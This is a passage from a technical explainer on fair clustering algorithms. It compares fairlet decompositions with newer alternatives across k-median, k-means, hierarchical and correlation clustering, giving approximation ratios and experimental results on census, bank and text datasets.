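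Merging also works only if points are added but never removed. *Fair Clustering in the Sliding Window Model* proves that when only the most recent points count, exact fairness with any bounded approximation ratio requires memory proportional to the number of those points. Cheng and colleagues note that small coresets are still possible in that setting if the colour limits may be violated by a small percentage.

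### Fairlets and their alternatives compared

In this table, β is the approximation ratio of the colour-blind algorithm that a method uses, and the running times exclude that algorithm. The violations are in each paper's own measure, so a violation of 1 in Bercea and colleagues' paper and a violation of 2 in Cheng and colleagues' paper describe equally accurate rounding.

| Method | Objective | Groups allowed | Ratio | Violation | Running time |
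| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **With fairlets** | | | | | |
| Chierichetti and colleagues, flow | k-center | two, balance 1/t | 4 | none | polynomial |
| Chierichetti and colleagues, flow | k-median | two, balance 1/t | β + t as published; 2t + β with the safer merging rule | none | polynomial |
| Backurs and colleagues, tree | k-median | two, any r and b | O(d·(r⁸ + b⁸)·log n) for the fairlets, plus (r + b)·β | none | O(d·n·log n) |
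| Böhm and colleagues, matching | k-median | any number, equal size | β + 2 | none | polynomial |
| Schmidt and colleagues, matching | k-means | two, equal size | 5.5β + 1 | none | polynomial |
| **Without fairlets, or with fractional ones** | | | | | |
| Bercea and colleagues, exact ratios | k-center | any number, separate | 5 | none | polynomial |
| Bercea and colleagues, essentially fair | k-center | any number, separate | 3 | 1 per colour | one linear program with about n² variables |
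| Bercea and colleagues, essentially fair | k-median | any number, separate | β + 2 | 1 per colour | one linear program with about n² variables |
| Bera and colleagues | k-median | any number, may overlap | β + 2 | 4Δ + 3, or 3 if separate | repeated linear programs with at most n·k variables |
| Bera and colleagues | k-means | any number, may overlap | (2 + √β)² | 4Δ + 3, or 3 if separate | repeated linear programs with at most n·k variables |
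| Song and colleagues | k-means | any number, may overlap | 4β + 1 + ε | 2 if separate | polynomial in fixed dimension |
| Cheng and colleagues | k-means | any number, may overlap | 2β + 1 + ε | 4Δ + 3, or 2 if separate | about (β/ε)² linear programs with about n² variables each, in fixed dimension |
| Vakilian | k-median | any number, separate, pairwise limits | O(log k) | none | polynomial |
| Vakilian | k-means | any number, separate, pairwise limits | O(k·log k) | none | polynomial |
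| *On Coresets for Fair Clustering in Metric and Euclidean Spaces* | k-median, Euclidean | any number | 1 + ε | none | near-linear in n, exponential in k |

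## How do fairlets perform on real data?

On real data, fairlet methods reliably produce clusters with the required ratio, even for millions of records, but several newer methods produce more compact balanced clusters. The tree method takes about twelve minutes on 2,458,285 census records. A 2026 method that doesn't use fairlets is usually faster on the same records, and the total distance from points to their cluster centers is 13% lower on average.

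### Samples of up to 1,000 records

Chierichetti and colleagues ran the first tests in 2017, on samples from three public datasets: hospital records of diabetes patients, calls from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, and records from the 1994 US census.

| Dataset | Records in the sample | Colours | Attributes used for distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 1,000 | women and men | numeric attributes such as age and time in hospital |
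| Bank | 1,000 | married and not married | numeric attributes such as age, account balance and duration |
| Census | 600 | women and men | numeric attributes such as age, "fnlwgt", education, capital gain and weekly working hours |

The experiments required a balance of at least 0.5 in every cluster and tested both k-center and k-median on each dataset. Colour-blind algorithms were run on the same samples for comparison. Their clusterings had very low balance, which kept falling as the number of clusters grew and reached 0 in four of the six cases. On Bank, colour-blind k-median produced three single-colour clusters from k = 12 onwards.

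The small samples may explain part of this. If 600 people form 20 clusters, the average cluster has 30 members, and some have far fewer. In a population that is two-thirds male, three people picked at random will all be the same sex a third of the time.

Colour-blind clusterings of larger datasets also become less balanced as k grows, but not always by as much. Mantuano and colleagues ran colour-blind k-means on 40,004 Bank records and on the full 1990 census dataset. As k rose from two to fifteen, balance fell from 0.46 to 0.07 on Bank and from 0.93 to 0.36 on the census data.

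### Why more clusters stop helping

In the 2017 tests, the cost of the fair clusterings approached the cost of the fairlet decomposition as k grew. With 20 clusters, the two k-median costs were within 2% of each other on all three datasets, according to figures that Backurs and colleagues later read off the plots.

The earlier bound for merging fairlets explains why: adding clusters reduces only the cost of clustering the representatives. This cost reaches 0 when every fairlet is its own cluster, but the distances within the fairlets remain. A colour-blind clustering can reach a total cost of 0 by giving every point its own cluster. In the earlier example with eight points on a line, which is an extreme case, two balanced clusters already cost 26, the same as four separate pairs, so adding a third or fourth cluster does not lower the cost.

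Chierichetti and colleagues describe the decomposition cost as a lower bound on the cost of the best fair clustering. That can hold only for the cheapest decomposition, and with t = 2 their flow method may return fairlets that cost up to twice as much. The lower bound in their plots therefore applies to their method, and other fair clusterings might cost less.

Still, balance itself also imposes a floor, and it is high when the colours lie far apart. Mantuano and colleagues show this with two artificial datasets of 21 points in three equal groups. In one dataset, all three groups come from the same random distribution. In the other, each group has its own. These are the lowest k-means costs they found, with a required balance of 1 for the fair clusterings:

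| Groups | Colour-blind, k = 2 | Colour-blind, k = 5 | Balanced, k = 2 | Balanced, k = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same distribution | 1.756 | 0.509 | 1.948 | 0.721 |
| Separate distributions | 1.905 | 0.468 | 3.013 | 2.723 |

Going from two clusters to five reduces the cost of the balanced clustering by 63% when the groups overlap, but by only 10% when they are separate. An exact solver proved that the first three balanced costs are optimal. It ran out of time on the last one, but four different methods found the same value.

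The pattern also holds for k-center. In tests by Arutyunova and colleagues with one to 100 clusters, the fairlets accounted for most of the final radius.

### Faster fairlets on larger datasets

Backurs and colleagues compared their tree method with the 2017 flow method for k-median with 20 clusters. They drew their own samples of the same sizes. The 2017 costs in this table are approximate because they come from a plot.

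| Dataset | Fairlets, flow | Fairlets, tree | Final clusters, flow | Final clusters, tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 9,836 | 2,971 | 9,909 | 4,149 |
| Bank | 5.46 × 10⁵ | 5.24 × 10⁵ | 5.55 × 10⁵ | 6.03 × 10⁵ |
| Census | 3.59 × 10⁷ | 2.31 × 10⁷ | 3.65 × 10⁷ | 2.41 × 10⁷ |

The tree method's fairlets had a lower cost than the 2017 fairlets on all three datasets, so the paper reports improvements on all instances. But the tree method's final clustering of the Bank dataset had a cost about 9% higher than in 2017. Merging the fairlets added 0.79 × 10⁵ to the cost in the 2019 tests, compared with 0.09 × 10⁵ in the 2017 tests. Merging also added more in 2019 on the other two datasets. The two programs used different colour-blind algorithms for this step.

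The large improvement on Diabetes is not a credible comparison of the methods. With t = 2, the minimum-cost flow has at most twice the cost of any decomposition of the same points with a balance of at least 0.5. Twice the later result of 2,971 is 5,942, far below the 9,836 reported in 2017. Either the two teams used different points or distances, or the 2017 program did not find the minimum-cost flow. Different attributes are a likely explanation, since Backurs and colleagues used just age and time in hospital, which the 2017 paper gives only as examples.

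The Census costs are also hard to interpret because neither paper mentions rescaling the attributes. A total of 2.41 × 10⁷ for 600 people is about 40,000 per person, while age, years of education and weekly working hours are all below 100. Nearly all of the cost must come from capital gains and "fnlwgt", a statistical weight that indicates how many people a record represents. Clusters based mainly on this weight don't group people who have much in common.

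The tree method's clearest advantage is that it can handle entire datasets. Backurs and colleagues measured these running times with 20 clusters:

| Dataset | Records | Attributes | Required balance | Building fairlets | Whole method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank | 4,520 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.23 s | 7.63 s |
| Census, 1994 | 32,560 | 5 | 0.45 | 5.18 s | 14.19 s |
| Diabetes | 101,765 | 2 | 0.8 | 7.42 s | 14 s |
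| Census, 1990 | 2,458,285 | 25 | 0.5 | 349.08 s | 750.09 s |

Building the fairlets took less time than merging them on every dataset except Diabetes, so it was no longer the main bottleneck. The paper gives no clustering costs for these full runs. Evidence about clustering quality at this scale comes from researchers who later compared their own methods with the tree method.

### Letting the centres and assignments change together

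Mantuano and colleagues introduced three heuristics (methods without a proven approximation ratio) for fair k-means in May 2026. All three choose k starting centres with k-means++, which picks points at random but favours those far from the centres already chosen. They then alternate between assigning points and moving centres, as Lloyd's algorithm does, but with a fair assignment. They stop when a round lowers the k-means objective by less than 0.1%. The methods differ mainly in how they assign points.

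The integer-program method, MPFC, uses an optimisation solver to find the fair assignment of individual points that minimises the clustering objective. It can handle several protected attributes at once and extra rules such as limits on cluster size, but it becomes slow on large datasets.

The staged-flow method, MS-FlowFC, assigns one group at a time, starting with the largest, whose members go to their nearest centres. If a cluster receives 30 married clients and the required balance is 0.5, it must then receive between 15 and 60 single clients. A minimum-cost flow finds the optimal way to assign all single clients within such limits. The method handles only one protected attribute. Because the limits must be whole numbers, a cluster may fall slightly short of the target balance, but Mantuano and colleagues found the shortfalls negligible in datasets with many more points than clusters.

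The batch method, S-MPFC, is designed for millions of points. It uses colour-blind k-means to divide the data into batches of similar points, then counts the members of each group in every batch. The solver assigns whole batches to clusters so that the combined counts meet the target. The census tests used 100 batches, averaging about 24,600 people each.

Unlike a fairlet, a batch can have any mix of colours, or a single colour. Similar people can therefore stay together even if they all belong to the same group, as long as their cluster also gets batches that restore the balance. All three heuristics can also revise their assignments each time the centres move.

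### Results on Bank and census records

Mantuano and colleagues compared their heuristics with the published program for the tree method. Each method ran up to 100 times with different random starts, within a limit of one hour, and they kept the best result. On the 40,004 Bank records, they tested four numbers of clusters and three target balances. These are the k-means costs for the strictest target, which is close to the dataset's own balance of 0.47:

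| Clusters | Colour-blind | Integer program | Staged flow | Tree fairlets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2,396 | 2,397 | 2,397 | 2,426 |
| 5 | 1,326 | 1,389 | 1,402 | 1,831 |
| 10 | 824 | 951 | 980 | 1,525 |
| 15 | 678 | 810 | 841 | 1,488 |

With fifteen clusters, the integer-program method achieved a k-median objective 46% lower than the tree method's. Over all twelve tests, its objective was 24% lower on average, and the staged-flow method's was 23% lower. A general-purpose commercial solver given an hour per problem also did better than the tree method every time, by an average of 17%.

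The tree method's results varied considerably with the random start. A single run of either new heuristic usually gave a lower objective value than the tree method's best run, so unlucky starts don't explain the gap.

On the 1990 census data, the batch method took between 1.9 and 3.4 seconds per run, including the time to build the batches. The tree method took between 719 and 857 seconds. On average, the batch method took 99.7% less time and its k-median objective was 6.7% lower. The tree method had the lower objective in only one of the twelve tests, by less than 1%. The staged-flow method reduced the objective by 12.7% on average and took 55% less time per run.

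Some of the speed difference may come from software. The tree program is written in Python and MATLAB, while the new heuristics use highly optimised libraries. However, the tree program's times were not unusual. With a required balance of 0.5, its runs took 719 to 751 seconds, close to the 750 seconds that Backurs and colleagues measured in 2019.

Batching can cause difficulties when one group is rare. Mantuano and colleagues also tested 944,882 sensor readings from a water treatment plant, including 54,584 taken while the plant was under attack. With only 100 batches, few may contain any attack readings, and the solver sometimes spent a long time searching for a valid assignment. They recommend using more batches in such cases.

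### Fairlets with more than a thousand members

The Bank tests put the tree method at an unnecessary disadvantage. The method's program needs the target balance as a ratio of two whole numbers, and Mantuano and colleagues chose the ratio closest to each target from below, with numbers up to 1,000. For the strictest target with fifteen clusters, this gave 415 single clients for every 893 married ones, so a fairlet could have up to 1,308 members. If all fairlets were that large, there would be only about 31 to divide among the fifteen clusters.

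Much simpler ratios would have met the same targets. For fifteen clusters, the options are:

| Target balance | Ratio used | Largest fairlet | Simpler ratio | Largest fairlet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.465 | 415:893 | 1,308 | 7:15 | 22 |
| 0.422 | 406:961 | 1,367 | 3:7 | 10 |
| 0.329 | 208:633 | 841 | 1:3 | 4 |

The simpler ratios are slightly stricter than the targets, but the dataset satisfies all of them. Mantuano and colleagues expected their rounding to favour the tree method a little because it loosened the target. They also note that large numbers raise the cost within fairlets, and this effect probably matters more.

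With two clusters, the tree method's k-median cost was 2,426 for the target ratio 67:144 and 2,536 for the looser target 335:792. Loosening the target can't raise the lowest possible cost, so the increase must come from the method. The larger numbers in the second ratio allowed fairlets of up to 1,127 members instead of 211. They also made each run take about four times as long, which left time for fewer attempts.

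Ratios with large numbers generally slow the program down. With 415:893, a run on the 40,004 Bank records took 201 seconds. With 9:10, a run on 61 times as many census records took only about four times as long. The theoretical running time does not depend on r or b, so the slowdown probably comes from the implementation.

The census tests provide a useful check because their ratios are simple. This table shows how much lower the new heuristics' costs were than the tree method's, averaged over the four numbers of clusters:

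| Required ratio | Largest fairlet | Staged flow | Batches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1:2 | 3 | 11.3% | 8.4% |
| 3:4 | 7 | 12.5% | 6.0% |
| 9:10 | 19 | 14.2% | 5.8% |

Even with at most three points per fairlet, the tree method had clearly higher costs than the staged-flow method. The gap was about half as large as on Bank, which suggests that oversized fairlets caused only part of the Bank gap. The datasets also differ in other ways, so a direct test would require rerunning the Bank experiment with simpler ratios.

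The batch method's advantage shrinks as the ratio becomes stricter, plausibly because 100 indivisible batches can be combined in fewer ways to reach a ratio close to 9:10 than to reach 1:2.

### Other comparisons

The tree method was designed for k-median, and Mantuano and colleagues adapted only its merge step to k-means. The method still built its fairlets from ordinary distances, not squared ones.

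This mismatch doesn't seem to be the main reason for the higher costs. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the tree method on both k-median and k-means in *Fair Clustering via Alignment*, and their own method had lower costs on both. Their method also did better than the 2017 fairlet method.

Their method shows why choosing fairlets first can be a handicap. Suppose the two groups are equally large. If points x and y form a pair with midpoint m, and their cluster has its centre at c, the pair contributes

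‖x − y‖²/2 + 2‖m − c‖²

to the k-means cost. A fairlet method chooses the pairs that minimise the first term, and only then looks for centres that reduce the second. A slightly longer pair might have a midpoint much closer to a centre. Kim and colleagues therefore alternate between the two steps. With the centres fixed, they choose the pairs that minimise the whole sum, and with the pairs fixed, they run k-means on the midpoints. In their illustration with four points of each colour and two clusters, this lowers the cost from 10.22 to 9.82.

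If the groups have different sizes, a point can be matched partly to several others. The time needed to find the best matching grows with the cube of the number of points, so large datasets are split at random into parts of 1,024 points, and points are matched within each part.

They ran their k-means tests with 10 clusters on Adult (another name for the 1994 census data) and Bank, and with 20 on the 1990 census data. The costs below are averages per point after rescaling. The third method, FRAC, is a post-processing approach that Gupta and colleagues published in 2023.

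| Dataset | Colour-blind | Tree fairlets | FRAC | Alternating pairs and centres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 0.295 | 0.534 | 0.340 | 0.328 |
| Bank | 0.208 | 0.410 | 0.307 | 0.264 |
| Census, 1990 | 0.403 | 1.015 | 0.537 | 0.477 |

All three fair methods came close to the highest possible balance, with the tree method slightly further from it than the other two. On the 1990 census data, colour-blind k-means had a balance of only 0.024, while the tree method reached 0.937 out of a possible 0.969.

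Fairlets compared well with some alternatives. On Bank, a 2021 post-processing method by Esmaeili and colleagues had a higher clustering cost than the tree method (0.685 against 0.410) and a lower balance. A method by Ziko and colleagues, which adds a penalty for imbalance to the clustering objective, had low costs but could not reach a balance above 0.749 on the census data, so it may not suit a bank that has to meet a fixed ratio.

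None of these comparisons is neutral, because Kim and colleagues and Mantuano and colleagues were testing their own methods. The two groups also used many of the same public datasets. In *An algorithmic perspective on fair clustering*, Vakilian says that representative datasets and benchmarks are crucial for putting theory into practice, and that studies of deployment often reveal trade-offs that are missing from algorithmic models.

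### How much balance costs

Chierichetti and colleagues define the price of fairness as the ratio between the costs of colour-blind and fair clustering. If the fair clusters come from an inefficient method, this ratio overstates what balance really costs. The results of Mantuano and colleagues on the 1990 census data make the difference visible. This table shows how far each method's cost exceeded the colour-blind cost:

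| Required ratio | Clusters | Colour-blind balance | Staged flow | Batches | Tree fairlets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1:2 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 1:2 | 5 | 0.49 | 0.0% | 1.9% | 14.7% |
| 1:2 | 10 | 0.46 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 17.4% |
| 1:2 | 15 | 0.36 | 2.9% | 9.3% | 26.1% |
| 9:10 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| 9:10 | 5 | 0.49 | 7.1% | 16.9% | 24.5% |
| 9:10 | 10 | 0.46 | 11.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |
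| 9:10 | 15 | 0.36 | 15.7% | 36.4% | 45.4% |

With two clusters, the colour-blind solution already meets both balance requirements, so enforcing them should not increase the total distance from points to their cluster centres. With five clusters and a required ratio of 1:2, the colour-blind solution has a balance of 0.49, just below the required 0.5. The staged-flow method corrects this with a 0.02% increase in total distance, while the tree method adds 14.7%. With fifteen clusters and a ratio of 9:10, about two thirds of the increase from the tree method was avoidable. The true share may be higher, because the staged-flow method may not find the best fair clustering either.

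It is surprising that small fairlets raise the k-median objective so much here. The census data contain nearly as many women as men, so most people should have a close match of the other sex. The tree may be responsible, since its grid in 25 dimensions can easily separate close neighbours. An exact matching might find much better fairlets, but it would be too slow for 2.5 million records.

How much balancing raises the clustering cost also depends on how strict the balance measure is for each group. Mantuano and colleagues tested 5,000 Bank records from married, single and divorced clients. With five clusters, raising the balance from 0.12 to about 0.19, almost the highest possible value, increased the cost by only 0.4%. For married and single clients alone, near-maximum balance with five clusters had raised the cost by 4.8%. With three groups, balance compares the rarest group in a cluster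 with the most common one, and the small number of divorced clients keeps the target low. A cluster with 100 married clients then needs only 19 single ones, although the sample has 47 for every 100 married.

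## Do fairlets work for other kinds of clustering?

Fairlets also work for hierarchical clustering, which arranges the data in a tree, and for correlation clustering, which needs only a label of "similar" or "dissimilar" for each pair of points. But methods that repair a finished clustering now have better guarantees for correlation clustering and for the hardest of three hierarchical clustering objectives.

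The two-step reduction carries over to a new objective if three conditions hold:

- The union of two fair clusters is fair.
- Whenever there is a good fair clustering, there are also good fairlets, by some measure that an algorithm can compute.
- Keeping those fairlets whole makes the final clustering only a little worse than the best fair one.

The first condition depends only on the fairness rule. For k-median, the other two follow from the triangle inequality, and the measure is the distance from each point to its fairlet's centre. Trees and labelled pairs have no centres, so they need a different measure.

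### Trees of clusters

A hierarchical clustering is a tree of clusters. The root is the whole dataset, each cluster splits into smaller ones, and the leaves are single points. The tree is useful when nobody knows the right number of clusters. In *Fair, Polylog-Approximate Low-Cost Hierarchical Clustering*, Knittel, Springer and colleagues (2023) give the example of a news archive in which each search term returns one cluster of articles. Without a fairness rule, a search for "global warming" might return only liberal articles.

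A tree is fair if all its clusters except the single points are fair. Since unions of fair clusters are fair, only the lowest clusters above the leaves need to be checked. These can be fairlets, and a colour-blind algorithm can build the rest of the tree on top of them.

Ahmadian, Epasto and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Hierarchical Clustering*, studied three objectives. Let N(i, j) be the size of the smallest cluster that contains both i and j. Each objective is a sum over all pairs of points, where d is a distance and s a similarity:

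| Objective | Contribution of each pair | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value | d(i, j) × N(i, j) | maximise |
| Revenue | s(i, j) × (n − N(i, j)) | maximise |
| Cost | s(i, j) × N(i, j) | minimise |

All three favour trees that separate unlike points near the root and similar points near the leaves.

For value, the measure of a fairlet is the sum of the distances between all pairs of its points. If these sums add up to at most a fraction ε of the total distance between all pairs in the dataset, a colour-blind algorithm with ratio β gives a fair tree with ratio β(1 − ε). Ratios are below 1 because the goal is to maximise value. Average linkage, which repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance, has a ratio of 2/3.

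If each fairlet has one blue point and at least three red ones, and distances may violate the triangle inequality, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any finite approximation ratio for the smallest sum of distances inside fairlets unless P = NP. But the reduction works as long as this sum is small compared with the total of all distances in the dataset. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore start with arbitrary fairlets and swap two points of the same colour whenever this lowers the sum enough. For 5,000 red-blue pairs, the final sum is at most about 1/5,000 of the total.

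Random pairs meet the same bound on average, because any given red and blue have a 1 in 5,000 chance of being partners. In practice, though, the swaps help a great deal. The researchers compared the value of their fair trees with that of a colour-blind average-linkage tree, here on samples of 12,800 records:

| Dataset and protected attribute | Colour ratio | Random fairlets | After swaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
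| Census, gender | 1:3 | 88.0% | 99.4% |
| Census, race | 1:7 | 84.9% | 99.9% |
| Bank, marital status | 1:2 | 92.8% | 99.5% |
| Bank, age | 2:3 | 93.3% | 99.6% |

A likely reason for the 12% loss in the first row is that random fairlets all resemble the dataset's average, so the tree above them has little to separate. Distances inside the random fairlets made up only 0.019% of the total, which is too small to explain the loss.

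The loss isn't always this small. Suppose 5,000 red applicants are identical, 5,000 blue applicants are identical, and every red is at distance 1 from every blue. A colour-blind binary tree separates the colours at the root and achieves the highest possible value. A binary tree whose clusters are all perfectly balanced achieves only about two thirds of that value, whichever fairlets it is built from. The good results on census and bank records therefore depend on the groups overlapping.

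For revenue, the guarantee depends only on the size of the fairlets. If the largest fairlet has m of the n points, the guaranteed ratio is multiplied by 1 − 2m/n, a reduction of 0.04% for pairs among ten thousand applicants. Average linkage then guarantees about a third of an upper bound on revenue. On samples of 1,600 records, the fair trees reached between 62% and 82% of that bound.

### Why the cost objective is harder

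Revenue and cost always add up to n times the total similarity, so the same tree is best for both. But a tree with nearly optimal revenue can still have a cost far above the minimum. Suppose 10,000 applicants form 5,000 pairs, with similarity 1 within each pair and 0 between pairs. The best colour-blind tree keeps each pair together until the last split, for a cost of 2 and a revenue of 9,998 per pair. A tree with 99% of that revenue costs about 102 per pair, or 51 times the minimum.

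For the cost objective, Ahmadian and colleagues use a different method. They take a layer of clusters from a tree built without regard to colour, combine clusters with opposite colour surpluses, and move some points to balance the result. For two equally large groups, the approximation ratio is O(n^(5/6)·log^(5/4) n). Any tree is within a factor of n/2 of the best one. Ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller than n only for datasets of more than about twenty billion points. The researchers did not test the method.

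In *Generalized Reductions* (2022), Knittel, Springer and colleagues lowered the ratio to n^δ times a power of log n, for any constant δ above 0, and allowed more than two groups. Their 2023 method starts at the root of a colour-blind tree and moves subtrees until the root has several children of similar size. It then merges children with different colour mixes and repeats the process inside each merged cluster. This multiplies the original tree's ratio by only O(log² n), but the balance is approximate, and small errors can build up from level to level.

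### Similar and dissimilar pairs

In correlation clustering, every pair of points has a plus label if the two are similar and a minus label if they are not. A disagreement is a plus pair split between clusters or a minus pair placed in the same cluster, and the goal is to minimize the number of disagreements. The number of clusters doesn't have to be set in advance, because the labels determine how many are worthwhile.

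Ahmadian, Epasto and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Correlation Clustering*, define the cost of a fairlet decomposition without any distances. They add up

- the number of minus pairs inside each fairlet, and
- for every two fairlets, the number of plus pairs or minus pairs between them, whichever is smaller.

The merge step either joins two fairlets, which gets every minus pair between them wrong, or separates them, which gets every plus pair between them wrong. The fairlet cost therefore counts the disagreements that no merging can avoid.

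In an example with fairlets {r₁, b₁} and {r₂, b₂}, all pairs are similar except that b₁ is unlike both reds. The first fairlet contains one minus pair. Between the fairlets there are three plus pairs and one minus pair, so the fairlet cost is 2. Joining the fairlets causes two disagreements, while separating them causes four.

In the second step, each fairlet becomes a node. The label between two nodes is the majority label among the pairs of points between their fairlets, weighted by the number of pairs that have it. A colour-blind algorithm then clusters the nodes. Let OPT be the cost of the best fair clustering and F the cost of the chosen fairlets.

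1. The best decomposition costs at most OPT, because the best fair clustering is itself a division into fair sets.
2. Some clustering of the nodes costs at most OPT + F. To find one, pick a random point from each fairlet and send the whole fairlet to that point's cluster in the best fair clustering. The expected cost is within the bound.
3. Replacing the nodes with their fairlets adds at most F.

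If the fairlets are within a factor η of the best and the colour-blind algorithm has approximation ratio β on the nodes, the total is at most (β(1 + η) + η) · OPT.

Ahmadian and colleagues find fairlets by converting the problem to k-median. They represent each point as a row of n zeros and ones that shows which points it is similar to, including itself. The distance between two points is the number of positions in which their rows differ. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the matching methods for k-median fairlets apply. The conversion loses a factor of at most 4f, where f is the size of the largest fairlet.

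The published ratios are 256 when no colour may exceed half of a cluster, and 16.48·C² for C equally large colours in perfect balance. The second figure is slightly too low, since the paper's formula gives 20.48·C² + 4.12, or 86 for two colours. A tighter calculation is possible because matching finds the best k-median pairs, so η is only 8. *Creating Robust and Fair Graph Structures for Connectivity and Clustering* lists 1.437 as the best colour-blind ratio for unweighted labels. The weights between nodes can double that ratio, which gives a total of about 34.

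The experiments used books from two Amazon categories and texts by two authors, with category or author as the colour. This table shows the share of all pairs in disagreement. The last column gives the share for the better of two trivial fair solutions, a single cluster and random fairlets.

| Dataset | Plus pairs | Colour-blind | Fairlets | Trivial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 21% | 1.0% | 6.4% | 21.5% |
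| Reuters | 25% | 9.6% | 23.0% | 25.5% |
| Reuters | 50% | 18.1% | 35.0% | 50.2% |
| Reuters | 75% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 25.2% |
| Victorian novels | 25% | 10.9% | 21.2% | 25.1% |
| Victorian novels | 50% | 18.3% | 34.8% | 49.9% |
| Victorian novels | 75% | 20.3% | 23.7% | 25.1% |

Fairlets did well on the Amazon data, but in the last row they barely beat putting every text in one cluster. Texts by the same author tend to be similar, so mixing authors conflicts with the labels. A looser rule adds much less disagreement. When each of eight Victorian authors could make up at most half of a cluster, disagreement rose only from 24.9% to 25.5%.

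### The closest fair clustering

Chakraborty, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Representation*, start from a finished clustering and look for the fair clustering that changes it least. The distance between two clusterings is the number of pairs of points that are together in one and apart in the other. A clustering is fair if every cluster has exactly the same ratio of protected groups as the whole dataset.

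For two groups of equal size, their algorithm finds the closest fair clustering in O(n·log n) time. It keeps the largest balanced part of each cluster and cuts off the surplus, which is all one colour. It then repeatedly takes the smallest surplus and merges it with the same number of points from the smallest surplus of the other colour.

Suppose one cluster has six reds and two blues, and another has one red and five blues. The algorithm cuts four reds from the first and four blues from the second, and puts these eight points in a new cluster. The cuts separate 4 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 24 pairs, and the merge brings 4 × 4 = 16 new pairs together, so the distance is 40. Moving the four surplus reds into the second cluster instead would also give 40, and merging the two original clusters would give 48.

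The problem is NP-hard when the groups are unequal in size. If there are p blue points for every red point, the approximate method first makes the number of blue points in every cluster a multiple of p, then corrects the number of red points.

1. If a cluster's blues exceed a multiple of p by less than half of p, the cheaper choice is usually to cut the extra blues. Otherwise it is usually to add the missing ones. Blues cut from some clusters fill the gaps in others.
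2. If extra blues remain, they form new clusters of p blues each. If gaps remain, the algorithm cuts clusters where cutting costs least compared with adding.
3. Clusters with too many reds for their blues give the surplus to clusters with too few.

With p = 3, suppose one cluster has seven blues and one red, and another has five blues and three reds. Swapping a blue from the first with a red from the second leaves both clusters with six blues and two reds, at a distance of 28 from the original clustering.

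An algorithm is α-close if its result is at most α times as far from the original clustering as the closest fair clustering is. Steps 1 and 2 are within a factor of 3.5 of the best way to get multiples of p, and step 3 is within a factor of 3 of the best correction. Steps 1 and 2 may also move the clustering away from the closest fair one, so the total is α = 3.5 + 3 + 3.5 × 3 = 17, whatever the value of p. For ratios such as 9:10, a similar method gives α = 33.

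*Generalizing Fair Clustering to Multiple Groups* (Chakraborty, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem is NP-hard even with only three equally large groups. When the number of groups C is a power of two, the paper's algorithm balances pairs of colours, then pairs of those pairs, and so on. Each round at most triples the distance to the closest fair clustering, so α = O(C^1.6). For groups of any sizes, α is O(C^3.81).

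### How repair differs from fairlets

Fairlets are built before clustering and determine which points stay together. The repair starts with finished clusters and uses only the number of points of each colour in each cluster, so it can correct the output of any clustering algorithm, even one whose data or method is secret.

But the pair-counting distance ignores how alike people are. In the example with six reds and two blues, any four reds may leave, and their new partners may be nearby or far away. If the original clusters came from k-median, the repair gives no guarantee about the total distance from applicants to their centres. Fair assignment to fixed centres does account for those distances.

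Correlation clustering doesn't have this problem, because its objective also counts pairs. Changing one pair changes the number of disagreements by at most one. Let D be a colour-blind clustering with ratio β, F its α-close repair, and F\* the best fair clustering, with cost OPT. Then

cost(F) ≤ cost(D) + dist(D, F) ≤ cost(D) + α·dist(D, F\*) ≤ cost(D) + α·(cost(D) + OPT)

Since cost(D) is at most β·OPT, the ratio is β(1 + α) + α. This is the fairlet formula with α in place of η, but α is much smaller. For two groups of equal size, the repair is exact, so α = 1 and the ratio is 1 + 2 × 1.437 ≈ 3.87, compared with 34 for fairlets. With p blues for every red, the ratio is about 43 for any p, while the earlier guarantees grow with p².

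For C groups of equal size, repair improves the dependence on C from C² to C^1.6 when C is a power of two. For other values of C, the new bound has an extra logarithmic factor, which can cancel the gain when there are few groups.

### One fair clustering from several

Suppose three analysts cluster the same applicants, one by finances, one by work history and one by spending. The goal of consensus clustering is to find the clustering with the smallest total distance to all three. Fair consensus clustering also requires that clustering to be fair.

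*Towards Fair Representation* gives a simple method: repair each input clustering and return the repaired version with the smallest total distance to the inputs. If the repair is α-close, this has an approximation ratio of 2 + α. To see why, let F\* be the best fair consensus, Dᵢ the input closest to it, and Fᵢ the repaired version of Dᵢ. Since F\* is itself fair, Fᵢ is at most α·dist(Dᵢ, F\*) away from Dᵢ. The pair-counting distance obeys the triangle inequality, so for every input Dⱼ,

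dist(Dⱼ, Fᵢ) ≤ dist(Dⱼ, F\*) + dist(F\*, Dᵢ) + dist(Dᵢ, Fᵢ)

≤ dist(Dⱼ, F\*) + (1 + α)·dist(Dᵢ, F\*)

≤ (2 + α)·dist(Dⱼ, F\*)

The last step holds because no input is closer to F\* than Dᵢ. The algorithm tries every input, so it doesn't need to identify Dᵢ. The ratio is 3 for two equally large groups, 19 for p blues per red and 35 for other two-colour ratios. The bound holds for each input separately, so it also applies if the goal is to minimise the largest distance instead of the total.

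*A Generic Framework for Fair Consensus Clustering in Streams* (Chakraborty, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) improves the ratio for the total distance to α + 1.92 by using fair correlation clustering to construct more candidates. For two groups of equal size, the ratio falls from 3 to 2.92. A second version reads the input clusterings one at a time and keeps only a random sample, whose size grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Its ratio is α + 1.995 with high probability. Both versions work with any fairness rule for which an α-close repair exists.

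## Does a balanced cluster protect the people in it?

Balance guarantees that every cluster contains both colours in an acceptable ratio. It doesn't limit how far members of either group are from their cluster's centre, and swapping two people of the same colour between clusters doesn't affect it. It also places no limits on what a bank or a school does with the clusters. The protection is strongest when everyone in a cluster gets the same decision.

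### When the cluster decides

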